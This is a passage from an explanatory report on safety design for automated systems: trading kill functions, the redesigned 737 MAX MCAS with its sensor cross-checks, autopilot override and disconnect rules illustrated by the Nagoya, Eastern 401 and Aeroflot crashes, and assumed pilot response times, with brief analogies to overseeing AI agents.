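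The European Union sets a similar limit for investment firms that trade by algorithm. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm must count how many times it has applied a trading strategy and automatically disable the system after a preset number of repeated executions, until a designated staff member re-enables it. The firm must also have a kill function to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every trading venue it uses.

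A kill function cannot reverse trades already made, and someone usually has to decide to use it. If Knight's losses had built up evenly, stopping after five minutes would still have cost about $50 million. The router was making roughly 1,500 trades a second, so an automatic limit on the number of trades could have stopped it before anyone understood the problem.

### When the function is needed again

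Locking out a function means it won't be available if a real need for it returns. On the 737 MAX, the lockout also disables speed trim, which helps pilots feel when the aircraft has drifted from its trimmed speed.

In Boeing's design, not every sensor fault locks out MCAS. If the aircraft detects that one angle-of-attack sensor's electrical circuit has failed, MCAS keeps working with the other sensor. The FAA considered a second, independent failure on the same flight extremely improbable, and noted that any resulting false activation would be limited to one command. A strict activation limit can therefore make it reasonable to keep a function available after it loses some protection against false inputs.

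Letting a person authorise exceptions also reduces the drawbacks of a limit. A patient who is still in pain when the pump reaches its limit can call a nurse, who examines the patient and may give an extra dose. A trading firm that blocks every order also blocks those that would reduce an unwanted position. It can instead allow only orders that reduce risk, but it should send them through a separate system, because the one that has just failed may not identify them correctly.

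How many repeats to allow depends partly on what can be learned from each failed attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of faults on a power line are temporary, and that each reconnection has a 75% chance of succeeding if the fault is temporary and no chance if it is permanent. After one failed attempt, the chance that the fault is temporary drops to 50%. After two it is 20%, and after three about 6%, so a fourth attempt is unlikely to restore power. The limit also depends on the harm another attempt could do. In dry areas of California, electricity companies turn off automatic reclosing during the fire season because reconnecting a fallen line even once could start a wildfire.

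## Cross-checking inputs before acting

A cross-checked input is a measurement that an automatic system uses only after comparing it with another source. Authority caps and overrides limit the harm from a false measurement, but the system still does the wrong thing and a person has to correct it. That person may be busy, because a false measurement often causes other trouble at the same time, as it did on the Lion Air flight. The European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, found in its *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021) that the 737's systems had come to depend more and more on angle-of-attack readings as the design evolved. An AI agent that pays an invoice based on a single email can make a similar mistake, even if a spending limit keeps the loss small.

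US certification rules also make it hard to justify relying on one source. Under section 25.1309(b), any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing must be extremely improbable. The angle-of-attack vanes stick out from the nose, where birds and ground equipment can hit them, and the Senate Commerce Committee's analysis treats the failure of one vane as probable.

### Comparison and voting

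With two sensors, a system can detect a disagreement but usually cannot identify which sensor is wrong. With three, it can reject the reading that differs from the other two. Suppose that each sensor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given flight, and that failures are independent.

| Arrangement | Chance of acting on a false reading | Chance of shutting itself off |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor, no check | 1 in 10,000 | None |
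| Two sensors, stop if they disagree | At most 1 in 100 million | About 2 in 10,000 |
| Three sensors, follow the majority | At most 3 in 100 million | At most 3 in 100 million |

Comparing two sensors makes false activation far rarer, but the function stops working whenever either sensor fails. With a third sensor, the function keeps working after one fails.

These figures are too optimistic if one cause can affect several sensors. In 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack vanes on a Lufthansa Airbus A321 froze at similar angles, so the software rejected the correct reading from the third and pitched the aircraft into a descent. This is a common-cause failure, and AI models that check one another's work can also make correlated errors.

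A simple way to vote among three sensors is to use the middle reading. If the readings are 1, 2 and 4 degrees, the result is 2, and it stays at 2 if the highest reading jumps to 40. The software does not have to identify the failed sensor.

Where a third sensor is impractical, a calculation can sometimes replace it. In still air with the wings level, an aircraft's angle of attack is roughly the angle of its nose above the horizon minus its climb angle. If the nose is 8 degrees up and the aircraft is climbing at 5 degrees, the angle of attack should be about 3 degrees. If one angle-of-attack vane reads 3 degrees and the other 24, the calculation supports the first. The calculation is less accurate in gusts, and it is independent only if its inputs do not come from the vanes. The 737 uses angle-of-attack readings to correct its altitude, so a climb angle calculated from that altitude would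 not be fully independent.

### How the redesigned MCAS compares its sensors

The original MCAS read one vane at a time. In the redesign, both flight control computers receive both readings, and a check called the split vane monitor compares them once the flaps are up. According to the FAA's review, if the readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a specified time, the software disables MCAS and the speed trim function for the rest of the flight. A general caution light comes on, along with a SPEED TRIM FAIL light that the crew cannot reset, but the crew does not have to respond.

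If the readings are within 5.5 degrees of each other, the software takes the middle of three numbers: the left reading, the right reading and its previous result, which starts at zero. The result can rise only when both readings are above it and fall only when both are below it, so one vane reading high cannot trigger MCAS by itself.

The same method also handles small oscillations in one sensor. If the left vane reads a steady 4 degrees while the right swings between 1 and 7, the result stays at 4 once it reaches that value. This makes an oscillating reading less likely to re-arm MCAS repeatedly. However, if one vane reads a few degrees high, the result stays high for longer as the true angle falls, so MCAS is slower to undo its own movement and re-arm.

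The FAA's advisory board included a disagreement of 5.4 degrees, just inside the limit, among its simulator tests, and accepted the design.

### Would the threshold have prevented the accidents?

Both accidents involved errors far larger than the 5.5-degree threshold. KNKT found that Lion Air's left sensor read about 21 degrees too high. On the Ethiopian flight, the left vane showed 74.5 degrees after takeoff and the right showed about 15, a difference of about 59 degrees, according to the Ethiopian investigators' preliminary report.

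Either disagreement would have disabled MCAS soon after the crew raised the flaps. MCAS could not have acted while the monitor was timing the disagreement, provided the correct vane's reading stayed below the activation threshold. But a limit of 15 degrees would also have caught both faults, so the accidents are evidence for comparing the sensors, not specifically for a limit of 5.5 degrees.

The comparison protects only MCAS and speed trim, so the crews would still have faced the stick shaker and the conflicting displays. EASA confirmed in simulator sessions that the original procedure for unreliable airspeed gave crews too much to do. The revised procedure lets them silence a false stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker.

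### Missed faults and needless shutdowns

A tight threshold catches smaller errors but also shuts the function off when nothing is wrong. Boeing based its 5.5-degree threshold on the sensors' electrical and mechanical tolerances and on the brief differences in airflow that normally occur between the two sides of the nose.

To see how quickly false alarms fall as the threshold rises, suppose that the difference between two healthy sensors follows a bell curve around zero, with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees. (This figure is invented.)

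| Threshold | Share of checks in which healthy sensors exceed it |
|---|---|
| 3° | About 1 in 22 |
| 4.5° | About 1 in 370 |
| 6° | About 1 in 16,000 |

Requiring the disagreement to last also reduces false alarms. If healthy sensors had to differ by more than the 3-degree threshold on three independent checks in a row, the chance of a false alarm would fall to about 1 in 10,000. The improvement would be smaller in practice because the checks are not independent, since an aircraft flying slightly sideways may do so for several seconds. Waiting also gives a real fault more time to do damage.

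Disabling MCAS unnecessarily does little harm, while missing a sensor fault could make the crew fight the trim. This difference favours a fairly tight disagreement threshold. It also makes it reasonable to keep MCAS off for the rest of the flight after one lasting disagreement, because a faulty sensor may briefly appear to recover.

### Checking the computers as well

Comparing sensors does not help if a computer miscalculates from correct readings. During certification tests in a simulator, Boeing and the FAA introduced two very unlikely faults into a flight control computer's processor and memory, and the faults moved the stabilizer nose-down. FAA staff judged the result unacceptable. The FAA's advisory board reported that Boeing then reclassified the faults as catastrophic and added the one-second check between the two computers, known as the cross-computer trim monitor.

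The monitor acts by itself, so surviving such a fault no longer depends on how quickly the pilots react. According to the FAA's review, the standby computer calculates from the same data as the computer in charge, so a difference between their commands points to a computing fault rather than a sensor fault. The healthy computer takes over speed trim, and the autopilot disconnects with a warning if it was running on the blocked computer.

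The monitor could fail without anyone noticing, so the software tests the switches it uses to block commands each time the computers start up and after every landing. During test flights of the new software, a stabilizer warning light came on falsely because the two computers were working from slightly different data, and Boeing revised the software to prevent this. When two healthy computers have more closely matched inputs, designers can safely treat a smaller disagreement as a fault. But if the computers share inputs, wrong data will lead both to make the same mistake, so the aircraft also needs the sensor comparison.

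### What to do after a disagreement

After detecting a disagreement, a system can stop, continue with less protection, or hand the problem to a person. Stopping is appropriate for MCAS because EASA's flight tests confirmed that the aircraft remains stable without it. A function that must keep working needs a way to identify the faulty source.

If a wiring fault disables one angle-of-attack vane, MCAS can keep operating on the other because the computer that reads the faulty sensor marks its data as invalid. A bent or miscalibrated vane sends a plausible signal that the computer marks as valid, so MCAS can detect that the two readings differ but not which one is wrong.

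After the redesign, every MAX shows pilots an AOA DISAGREE message when the two vanes differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. A smaller difference, such as 7 degrees, would disable MCAS without producing the message. Separate thresholds make sense because MCAS can shut down without any work for the crew, while the message leads pilots to the demanding checklist for unreliable airspeed.

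The FAA did not consider the lack of an AOA DISAGREE message on earlier aircraft unsafe in itself, but required the message because the revised procedures rely on it. Its advisory board still saw a problem with the message's priority. Alerts that require immediate action are normally red warnings. AOA DISAGREE is an amber caution, although its checklist now leads to steps that pilots must perform from memory. The board asked Boeing to give the alert a suitable priority and left the matter open for a longer-term solution.

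The AOA DISAGREE alert does not identify the faulty side, but a crew can work it out by checking a third source. In AOPA's *Return of the 737 Max*, airline pilot Peter Bedell describes a simulator session in which his crew lost one side's angle-of-attack data at takeoff. They compared the captain's and first officer's instruments with the standby display, found that two of the three agreed, and gave control to the pilot with the correct information. The MCAS software does not have a third source to compare. Bedell cautioned that such a failure is different in a real aircraft, where it takes pilots by surprise.

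### The European demand for another source

EASA wanted the aircraft to do more of this work itself, and asked Boeing to consider a third angle-of-attack sensor. Boeing studied the idea and declined, because the 737's sensors feed separate computers rather than a central one and adding another would have taken extensive engineering. FlightGlobal reported that EASA accepted there was "no formal requirement" for a third sensor. It agreed instead to better software checks and a manual switch for choosing the source of air data, but acknowledged that a failure might still disable some of the speed trim system's functions.

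Boeing calls the result the enhanced angle-of-attack system. Its five software monitors check whether each vane behaves as it should in particular situations. Boeing's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026) describes three of them:

- As the aircraft lifts off, a vane should briefly rotate to a high angle.
- Once the aircraft has gained enough speed after takeoff, the vane should read close to zero.
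- If a vane jumps to a very high angle and its anti-icing current stops, a bird has probably hit it.

When an angle-of-attack (AOA) vane fails a check, the software blocks its data or substitutes a default value. It also shows the pilots an AOA FAIL message naming the left or right vane. A vane reading 21 degrees too high, like the one on the Lion Air flight, should fail the check after takeoff. Pilots also get a switch to silence the stick shaker, as Canada's regulator had demanded.

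Aviation Week's *Boeing Jump-Starts 737 MAX Angle-Of-Attack System Retrofits* describes the system as a third source of angle-of-attack data, although it adds no third vane. It may be better than a third vane in one respect, because it compares each vane with expected behaviour and so could detect two vanes that had failed in the same way and still agreed.

Boeing's engineers searched several million flight records from the MAX and the previous 737 generation, and concluded that the monitors would have caught every sensor failure they found. This is good evidence that the monitors work on known kinds of failure, though they may do less well on new ones. Boeing gave no figure for how often the monitors would reject a working vane.

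Boeing had proposed in 2021 to develop the system within two years. The FAA certified the first aircraft to include it, the 737-10, on 20 October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). In early December, European and Canadian regulators were still completing their own reviews, and Transport Canada expected to finish in early 2027 (Johnsson and Slutsken, 2026, *Canada closes in on final approvals for first Boeing 737 Max 10*).

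The US requirement covers every 737 MAX model. Newly certificated aircraft must have the enhanced system or an equivalent from October 2027, and airlines have until October 2029 to update those already in service. Until then, an older MAX can keep flying with a comparison that disables MCAS when the vanes disagree, but the pilots must work out which vane is wrong.

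## Giving way to force and switching off

Pilots can take back control from an airliner's autopilot in two main ways. They can push or pull on the controls until they reach the force threshold at which the autopilot gives way or disengages, or they can press a dedicated disconnect button on the control wheel. Using force suits a startled pilot, who will probably grab the controls before working out what is wrong. The button takes no strength, but the pilot has to realise that the autopilot is on.

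An autopilot that gives way without disengaging lets the pilot move one control surface but may keep moving the others. This led to a crash at Nagoya, Japan, in 1994.

### China Airlines flight 140

On 26 April 1994, an Airbus A300-600R arriving from Taipei crashed at Nagoya airport, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), found no malfunction that contributed to the crash. The pilots had been working against an autopilot that was operating as Airbus had designed it.

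Like a 737, the A300 has both a movable stabilizer and elevators. The first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which commands the aircraft to abandon the landing and climb. The times in the table are in seconds from that moment.

| Seconds | Event | Stabilizer, nose-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At about 1,070 feet, the first officer triggers the go-around lever and thrust rises | 5.3° |
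| 5 | The captain tells him he has triggered it | 5.3° |
| 13 | One of the pilots engages both autopilots, which go into go-around mode while the first officer is pushing the column | 5.3° |
| 15 | The autopilot starts to move the stabilizer nose-up | 5.3° |
| 18 | The captain tells the first officer to push down | moving |
| 32 | The stabilizer reaches its nose-up limit | 12.3° |
| 44 | The first officer disengages the autopilots | 12.3° |
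| 52 | An automatic stall protection increases thrust, which pushes the nose up | 12.3° |
| 58 | The captain takes over and pushes the column fully forward | 12.3° |
| 66 | The captain gives up the landing and applies thrust to climb away | 12.3° |
| 81 | The nose reaches 52.6° above the horizon and the aircraft stalls | about 8° |
| 100 | The aircraft hits the ground | – |

The investigators could not establish who engaged the autopilots or why. They thought the crew may have hoped the autopilots would return the aircraft to the normal descent path. The captain pointed out twice more that the aircraft was in go-around mode, but neither pilot managed to cancel that mode. Pressing the landing mode button was not enough, because the pilots first had to select other modes for both vertical and sideways guidance.

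The first officer's pushing only partly overrode the autopilot. Above a certain force, a mechanism disconnected the autopilot's actuator from the elevators, and it reconnected them when the pilot let go. The autopilot kept control of the stabilizer throughout. Because the aircraft was not climbing as go-around mode required, the autopilot trimmed the stabilizer further and further nose-up.

For a while the two efforts cancelled out. The aircraft flew level and then began to descend, which was what the pilots wanted, so they had little reason to think anything was seriously wrong. But the stabilizer and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, and the first officer was using up his elevator movement to hold the nose down, which left no margin for the extra nose-up push when thrust increased.

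He also tried the electric trim switch three times, presumably to relieve the force on the column. According to a post-accident NTSB letter to the FAA (1994), the switch disengaged the autopilot in most modes, but in landing and go-around modes it neither disengaged the autopilot nor moved the stabilizer.

When the first officer disengaged the autopilots, the stabilizer had been at its limit for 12 seconds, and it stayed there. "I still cannot push it down," he told the captain. Disengaging the autopilots stopped them from making things worse, but the crew still had to undo what they had already done. Holding the trim switch nose-down would have helped, but the captain used it only in short bursts. The investigators concluded that he did not know what position the stabilizer was in.

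The crew had few clues that the stabilizer was moving. Two indicators and two trim wheels beside the thrust levers showed the movement, but the cockpit was dark and the wheels were almost silent. Airbus originally designed a sound to accompany stabilizer movement in both manual and automatic flight. The British regulator complained that it sounded too much during automatic landings and asked Airbus to reduce it. Airbus responded by removing the sound whenever an autopilot was flying the aircraft.

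### The modification that China Airlines had not installed

Airbus already had a partial remedy. In 1985 another A300-600 had ended up badly out of trim after its crew and autopilot worked against each other. Airbus then developed a change that disengaged the autopilot when a pilot applied 15 kilograms of force (33 pounds) to the column. The French regulator approved it in 1988, but it did not work in go-around mode or in the last part of an automatic landing.

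Two more serious incidents followed, at Helsinki in 1989 and Moscow in 1991, both involving go-around mode. The NTSB reported that at Moscow an Airbus A310 pitched up so steeply that it nearly stalled. On the first pitch-up it climbed high enough for the autopilot to disengage. But the crew did not know the stabilizer's position, and the aircraft pitched up twice more before they regained control.

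In June 1993 Airbus issued a service bulletin to notify airlines of a modification that extended the force disconnect to go-around mode above 400 feet. The accident aircraft had the 1988 change but not this one. The investigators concluded that the 1993 modification would have disengaged the autopilots and kept the aircraft from getting so far out of trim.

Airbus had classed the bulletin as "recommended" rather than "mandatory", and China Airlines decided to modify each flight control computer the next time it needed repair, but none did before the crash. The investigators found that China Airlines had received the bulletin in July 1993, although Flight International reported a claim by Taiwan's regulator that Airbus had failed to notify its customers. Airbus can more fairly be criticised for not explaining the earlier incidents well enough for airlines to see the urgency. The repair centre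 in Singapore began installing the modification only in December 1993, so the airline had about four months to use it before the crash. After the accident, China Airlines modified its whole A300-600R fleet by early September 1994.

The manual warned pilots not to override the autopilot when it was working normally, but also described the override as protection against a malfunctioning autopilot. A pilot fighting the autopilot may not know whether it is working normally. The A300 also let pilots assist the autopilot with gentle force while it was joining the approach path, which may have encouraged the crew to think they could override it at any time. The captain had previously flown Boeing 747s, and the NTSB found that autopilots on Boeing and Douglas aircraft disconnected in several ways at any altitude and in any mode. Some of those aircraft also had switches that stopped electric trim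 when the pilot moved the column in the opposite direction, the same kind of protection that Boeing later disabled while MCAS was active.

In their recommendations to the French regulator, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission asked it to require several changes from Airbus:

- Pilots should be able to take control safely at any height, and in any phase of flight, by applying more than a certain force to the column.
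- Airbus should consider a function to prevent a long override from driving the stabilizer the other way, and review how its stall protection behaves when the aircraft is out of trim.
- A warning should actively alert pilots when the stabilizer nears an out-of-trim position or keeps moving for too long, whether or not the autopilot is on.
- The manual should explain what the override is for and how to recover from an out-of-trim condition.

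The investigators also doubted that training could fully solve the problem, since people under stress have trouble with functions they rarely use. Regulators soon made the 1993 modification compulsory. The FAA gave airlines 60 days to install it, and the French regulator gave them 24 months.

### What the US rules require when a pilot pushes back

The US requirements for autopilots are in section 25.1329 of 14 CFR, which the FAA revised in 2006. According to *SE032*, on the aviation safety website SKYbrary, the revision incorporated an earlier safety proposal that autopilots should yield to significant manual force. FlightGlobal reported that the FAA also pointed to four business-jet incidents, involving disconnections or improper procedures, that it said could easily have been accidents.

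Under the rule, published in the eCFR as *Flight guidance system*, the autopilot may not create a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force. The rule does not specify how designers must achieve this. The FAA suggests methods in an advisory circular, AC 25.1329-1C, but manufacturers may use another method that meets the rule. The FAA issued the circular in 2014 and lists its current form, *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems, Including Change 2*, as active.

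*Approval of Flight Guidance Systems*, with Change 1 (FAA, 2016), advises that the autopilot should disengage under a "significant" force, meaning one that shows a pilot intends to overpower it. A gentle bump of the column as a pilot gets into a seat should not disengage it. The FAA says that 25 pounds has proved suitable on some aircraft types outside the approach. That is half the force that the general handling rules allow for a brief one-handed pull. The FAA has accepted higher forces for some approaches, landings and go-arounds, to avoid unwanted disengagements. Sidesticks, the small hand controllers that replace the column on some aircraft, may need different figures.

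Steady force just below the threshold can be hazardous because the autopilot stays engaged. Suppose the autopilot disengages at 25 pounds and a pilot holds 20 pounds for half a minute, perhaps to "help" it through a manoeuvre. If the automatic trim opposes the push all that time, the aircraft could be far out of trim when the pilot pushes hard enough to disengage the autopilot. The FAA therefore says that sustained force below the threshold must not create a hazard, and gives opposing automatic trim as an example.

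Designers may still build an autopilot that never disengages when the pilot applies force to the controls. The aircraft must then remain safe however long the pilot overrides it, and when the pilot suddenly lets go. A system like the one at Nagoya could meet this requirement if its trim stopped whenever the pilot opposed it, but not if the stabilizer could run to its limit.

### The disconnect button and its backup

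Section 25.1329 requires a quick disconnect for the autopilot on each pilot's control wheel, and one for the automatic thrust control on the thrust levers. A pilot must be able to press the autopilot button with one hand on the wheel and the other on the thrust levers. The FAA advises that pilots should be able to reach it with a finger or thumb without changing their grip, and find it without looking. Designers should also consider whether a pilot can still use it when the wheel is far from its normal position or takes great force to hold.

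These details matter because pilots may need the button while struggling with the aircraft. Pilots can also confuse controls. The FAA mentions that pilots who move between aircraft types can confuse the go-around button and the automatic thrust disconnect. The Nagoya investigators thought the first officer may have made the same mistake, since the go-around lever sat just below the thrust lever's knob and moved in the direction a pilot's fingers naturally close.

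The rule requires manufacturers to assess what would happen if a pilot pressed the disconnect button and the autopilot stayed on. If the assessment shows that a second way to disconnect is needed, the FAA tells designers to consider whether it is independent of the first, whether each pilot can readily reach it, and whether it could fail unnoticed. For example, if the button and a switch on the instrument panel both send their signals through the same computer, one fault in that computer could disable both.

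The FAA accepts three kinds of backup: turning the autopilot's engagement switch off, moving a disengagement bar on the panel where pilots select modes, and using the trim switch on the control wheel. It does not accept circuit breakers. A crew may have time to find and pull one to silence a false alarm, as the revised 737 MAX procedure allows, but may not have time when the autopilot is flying the aircraft towards the ground.

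The trim switch makes a good backup because pilots already use it to relieve unwanted force, as the first officer at Nagoya tried to do. However, the FAA also allows designers to make manual trim inactive while the autopilot is on. In such an aircraft, the switch cannot serve as the backup, and a pilot who presses it in an emergency loses time discovering that it does nothing.

An aircraft has no safe state in flight, so designers must also consider what condition it will be in when the pilot presses the disconnect.

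### Warning before a disconnect that will jolt the aircraft

An autopilot can hide a growing problem by correcting for it. If ice builds up on one wing, the autopilot keeps the aircraft level by moving the ailerons, the surfaces that control roll, further and further to one side, so the pilots see an aircraft flying straight. When the autopilot disengages, it stops correcting, and the aircraft rolls suddenly before either pilot has a hand on the controls.

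The FAA calls its remedy "bark before bite". If the autopilot has been holding a large correction, a caution or warning should alert the pilots early enough for them to take hold of the controls and disengage it themselves. The circular suggests considering an alert for sustained corrections in roll or pitch, and for bank or pitch angles beyond the autopilot's normal limits. The FAA prefers the autopilot to stay on while the aircraft is out of trim. If the autopilot is designed to disengage automatically in that condition, the alert must come first and give the pilots time to respond.

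The alert also needs a sensible threshold of its own. If it sounds during ordinary flight, pilots may learn to ignore it, or the manufacturer may remove it, as happened with the A300's trim sound.

Section 25.1329 also limits how much disengagement may disturb the aircraft. In normal conditions, the disturbance must be minor and easy for pilots to handle. In rare conditions or after a failure, it may be larger, possibly with non-fatal injuries, but recovery must not take exceptional skill or strength.

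A force disconnect can itself cause a jolt. While the autopilot resists, the pilot has to pull hard to move the column a little. When the autopilot disconnects, that resistance vanishes and the same pull may move the column much further. Japanese investigators gave a similar explanation for a Japan Airlines accident on 8 June 1997, in which an MD-11 pitched violently during its descent towards Nagoya. They concluded that the captain had pulled the column to restrain the aircraft's speed, which disrupted the autopilot and sharply raised the nose. *The misconceptions of the accident investigation by Japanese Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission* (2014), from the pilots' union ALPA Japan, disputes this finding. Whichever account is right, the risk the investigators described is a reason to design for a smooth release.

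### When nobody notices that the automation has let go

Lowering the force threshold makes it easier for a pilot to take control, whether deliberately or by accident. The best-known example of an accidental takeover is Eastern Air Lines flight 401, a Lockheed L-1011 that crashed near Miami on 29 December 1972.

The NTSB's *Aircraft Accident Report* (1973) describes how the crew broke off their approach because the green light that confirms the nose wheel is locked down had not come on. They climbed to 2,000 feet and turned on the autopilot. The captain and first officer then tried to refit the light's jammed cover, while the second officer went below the cockpit floor to look at the landing gear.

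The aircraft began a slow descent that nobody noticed. When it was 250 feet below the selected altitude, a chime sounded for half a second, but no one mentioned it or corrected the descent. About a minute later, an air traffic controller saw an altitude of 900 feet on the radar display and asked how things were "comin' along", but did not mention the altitude because brief false readings were common. The aircraft hit the Everglades 94 seconds after the chime, seven seconds after the first officer noticed the problem. The crash killed 99 people, and two more died later from their injuries.

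The autopilot had probably not switched off completely, although the FAA's *Lockheed Model L-1011* attributes the crash to an inadvertent autopilot disconnection. The usual explanation, given in the encyclopedia article *Eastern Air Lines Flight 401*, is that someone nudged the control column and the autopilot changed from holding altitude to control wheel steering, which holds whatever pitch the pilot last set with the column. A light push could therefore start a descent that the autopilot would maintain.

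The investigators found that releasing altitude hold took about 15 pounds of force through one of the aircraft's two autopilot computers and about 20 pounds through the other. A push between about 15 and 20 pounds could have released it on the captain's side while the first officer's panel still showed the autopilot holding altitude.

On 23 March 1994, five weeks before the Nagoya accident, an Aeroflot Airbus A310 flying from Moscow to Hong Kong crashed in Siberia, killing all 75 people on board. One of the pilots had let his teenage son sit in the captain's seat. The boy held the control wheel against the autopilot for about half a minute, and the autopilot released the ailerons but kept controlling other parts of the flight. A light came on with no sound, and the pilots did not notice.

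The aircraft rolled into a steepening bank. By the time the pilots realized something was wrong, the bank was so steep that they had trouble getting back to the controls, and they lost control while trying to recover. The A310's autopilot, which partly disengaged on the Aeroflot flight in response to someone who did not mean to take over, is closely related to that of the A300-600, which stayed on at Nagoya while a pilot pushed hard against it.

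US rules now require a visible and audible warning, distinct from every other cockpit warning, whenever the autopilot disengages. The FAA advises that the sound last long enough for pilots to recognise it and continue until they silence it, for example by pressing the disconnect button.

A mode change doesn't necessarily trigger that warning, because the autopilot is still on. The rule requires the cockpit to display mode changes, but the FAA acknowledges that busy pilots can miss them and advises adding an alert if missing one could be dangerous. That advice matters more than the disengagement warning for a case like Eastern 401.

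### Choosing the threshold

No single force threshold separates every accidental bump from every deliberate push. As an invented example, suppose both follow bell curves, with accidental bumps averaging 8 pounds (standard deviation 5) and deliberate pushes averaging 40 pounds (standard deviation 10).

| Threshold | Bumps that disengage the autopilot | Deliberate pushes that fail to |
|---|---|---|
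| 15 pounds | About 1 in 12 | About 1 in 160 |
| 25 pounds | About 1 in 3,000 | About 1 in 15 |
| 35 pounds | About 1 in 30 million | About 1 in 3 |

The best threshold depends on how often bumps and deliberate pushes happen and how much harm each mistake does. If there are 1,000 bumps for every deliberate push, and a failure to disengage does ten times as much harm as an accidental disengagement, 25 pounds is the best of these three thresholds. If a loud warning and a smooth release make accidental disengagement a thousand times less harmful, 15 pounds is best. The warning therefore lets designers make the autopilot easier to overpower, but pilots might stop taking the warning seriously if it sounded after every twelfth bump.

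Designers can also require the force to last for a set time before the automation responds, as they can with a disagreement between sensors. This would screen out many brief bumps. At Nagoya the stabilizer moved about 0.4 degrees per second, so a one-second delay would have allowed only about 0.4 degrees of movement, while a ten-second delay would have allowed about 4 degrees, more than half of the total.

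Raising the threshold near the ground, or removing the force disconnect there, is harder to justify. An accidental disengagement during an automatic landing in fog could be dangerous, and Airbus argued that below 400 feet pilots would need only slight inputs. The NTSB replied that the stabilizer would still have time to reach its limit. On a normal approach at 140 knots, an aircraft takes about half a minute to descend the last 400 feet, and at Nagoya the stabilizer reached its limit in less than 20 seconds. Japanese investigators found that the same danger remained in a go-around begun at low height. If designers want the autopilot to resist accidental forces close to the ground, they also need to stop it from trimming against the pilot there.

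## Whether the person can notice and act in time

An override works only if the operator completes it before the automation does irreversible harm. The operator has to notice that something is wrong, decide what to do and reach the right control, and the control then has to take effect. These times add up to a time budget:

*t*(notice) + *t*(decide) + *t*(reach) + *t*(effect) < *t*(harm)

The same calculation applies to a person trying to halt an AI agent, which may finish a harmful action before anyone reads about it.

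Suppose a fault drives an aircraft's stabilizer nose-down at 0.27 degrees per second, the rate of the original MCAS, and nothing stops it. If the pilot can hold the aircraft with the column until the stabilizer has moved 3 degrees, the time to harm is 3 ÷ 0.27, or about 11 seconds. Assume the cutout switches take half a second to stop the movement. The 3-degree limit and the half-second are invented, but the response times come from guidance and experiments.

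| Time to notice, decide and reach the switches | Basis | Stabilizer movement when it stops |
|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | FAA guidance for testing autopilot faults in cruise | 1.2° |
| 8 seconds | Simulator studies of urgent alerts, fast end | 2.3° |
| 11 seconds | The same studies, slow end | 3.1° (too late) |
| 18 seconds | Pilots surprised by an autopilot | 5.0° (too late) |

The third row shows that some pilots lose the aircraft, but a designer who uses only the first will think the pilot has seven seconds to spare.

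### The response times assumed in certification

The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1C* (2014) divides a pilot's response to an autopilot fault into recognition and reaction. Recognition should normally take at least one second. In climb, cruise and descent, the test pilot then waits three more seconds before starting to recover. On approach, when pilots watch the aircraft closely, the wait is one second. The FAA's *AC 25.1329-1* (1965) already used the same three-second and one-second delays, on the grounds that at least one pilot monitors the autopilot at all times.

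The three-second delay offsets some of the advantage a test pilot has from knowing that a fault is coming. It allows for a pilot who is slow to act, but not for one who cannot tell what is wrong, because it begins only when the pilot recognises the fault.

KNKT found that Boeing had assumed crews would respond correctly to MCAS within three seconds. The House Transportation Committee reported the FAA's figure as four seconds, including one second for recognition.

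Boeing had reason to doubt these figures. In 2012 one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. The committee found the result in at least six internal Boeing documents, but found no record that the company had told the FAA. The MAX's chief project engineer told the committee he had always known that a runaway stabilizer would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene. But the test pilot had tried to intervene and was too late. One simulator run cannot establish a typical response time, but it should have led Boeing to test more pilots.

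On the two Lion Air flights, the response time depends on which action one counts. Both crews pulled on the column within a few seconds, so three seconds was a fair estimate for that action, but it did not stop MCAS. NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training* put both crews' response at about eight seconds, and ThePrint described an eight-second delay in using the electric trim switch. The crew that landed safely took 3 minutes and 40 seconds to recognise the problem and stop MCAS.

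The assumption also affected the design. Because Boeing expected a prompt response, it classed a false activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". KNKT found that Boeing therefore did not have to do the detailed failure analysis that could have exposed the reliance on one sensor. The rules also did not require a second sensor input for a "major" hazard.

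KNKT noted that the safety analysis left out the probability of human error, even though designers often rely on the crew to deal with a failure. If a sensor gives a false reading on one flight in 10,000, and one crew in ten responds too late, the airline would lose one flight in 100,000. Reducing that to one flight in a billion, roughly what regulators mean by "extremely improbable", would require that no more than one crew in 100,000 respond too late.

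### The alerts missing from Boeing's tests

The NTSB concluded in its September 2019 report that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots. Boeing's simulator trials had not included those alerts. KNKT added that the noise of the stick shaker could have kept the Lion Air crew from hearing the trim wheel, whose movement was one of the cues Boeing expected pilots to notice.

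The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA, numbered A-19-10 to A-19-16. They asked it to:

- require Boeing to reconsider every 737 MAX safety assessment that assumed an immediate and correct response, taking account of all the alerts a failure could produce, and to improve the design, procedures or training where needed
- require the same of manufacturers of other US-certified airliners, and notify foreign regulators
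- develop sound methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and then write them into its rules and guidance
- set standards for systems that help pilots identify the most urgent action, and then require such systems on airliners.

Progress has been clearest on the MAX, where the redesigned software handles disagreements between sensors without the crew's help. In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires the FAA to give more weight to human factors, meaning how people perceive, decide and act. GAMA (2023), a review by a manufacturers' trade association, covers pilot response time as one of its twelve topics. GAMA's *Flight Deck Human Factors Working Group* lists a 2024 document on identifying and assessing errors during certification.

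Better methods for testing assumptions have been slower to arrive. *Human Factors Information and Processes* (Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz, 2024), a literature review for the FAA, found no valid method or data source for reliably predicting what pilots will do in real operations, more than four years after the NTSB had asked for one.

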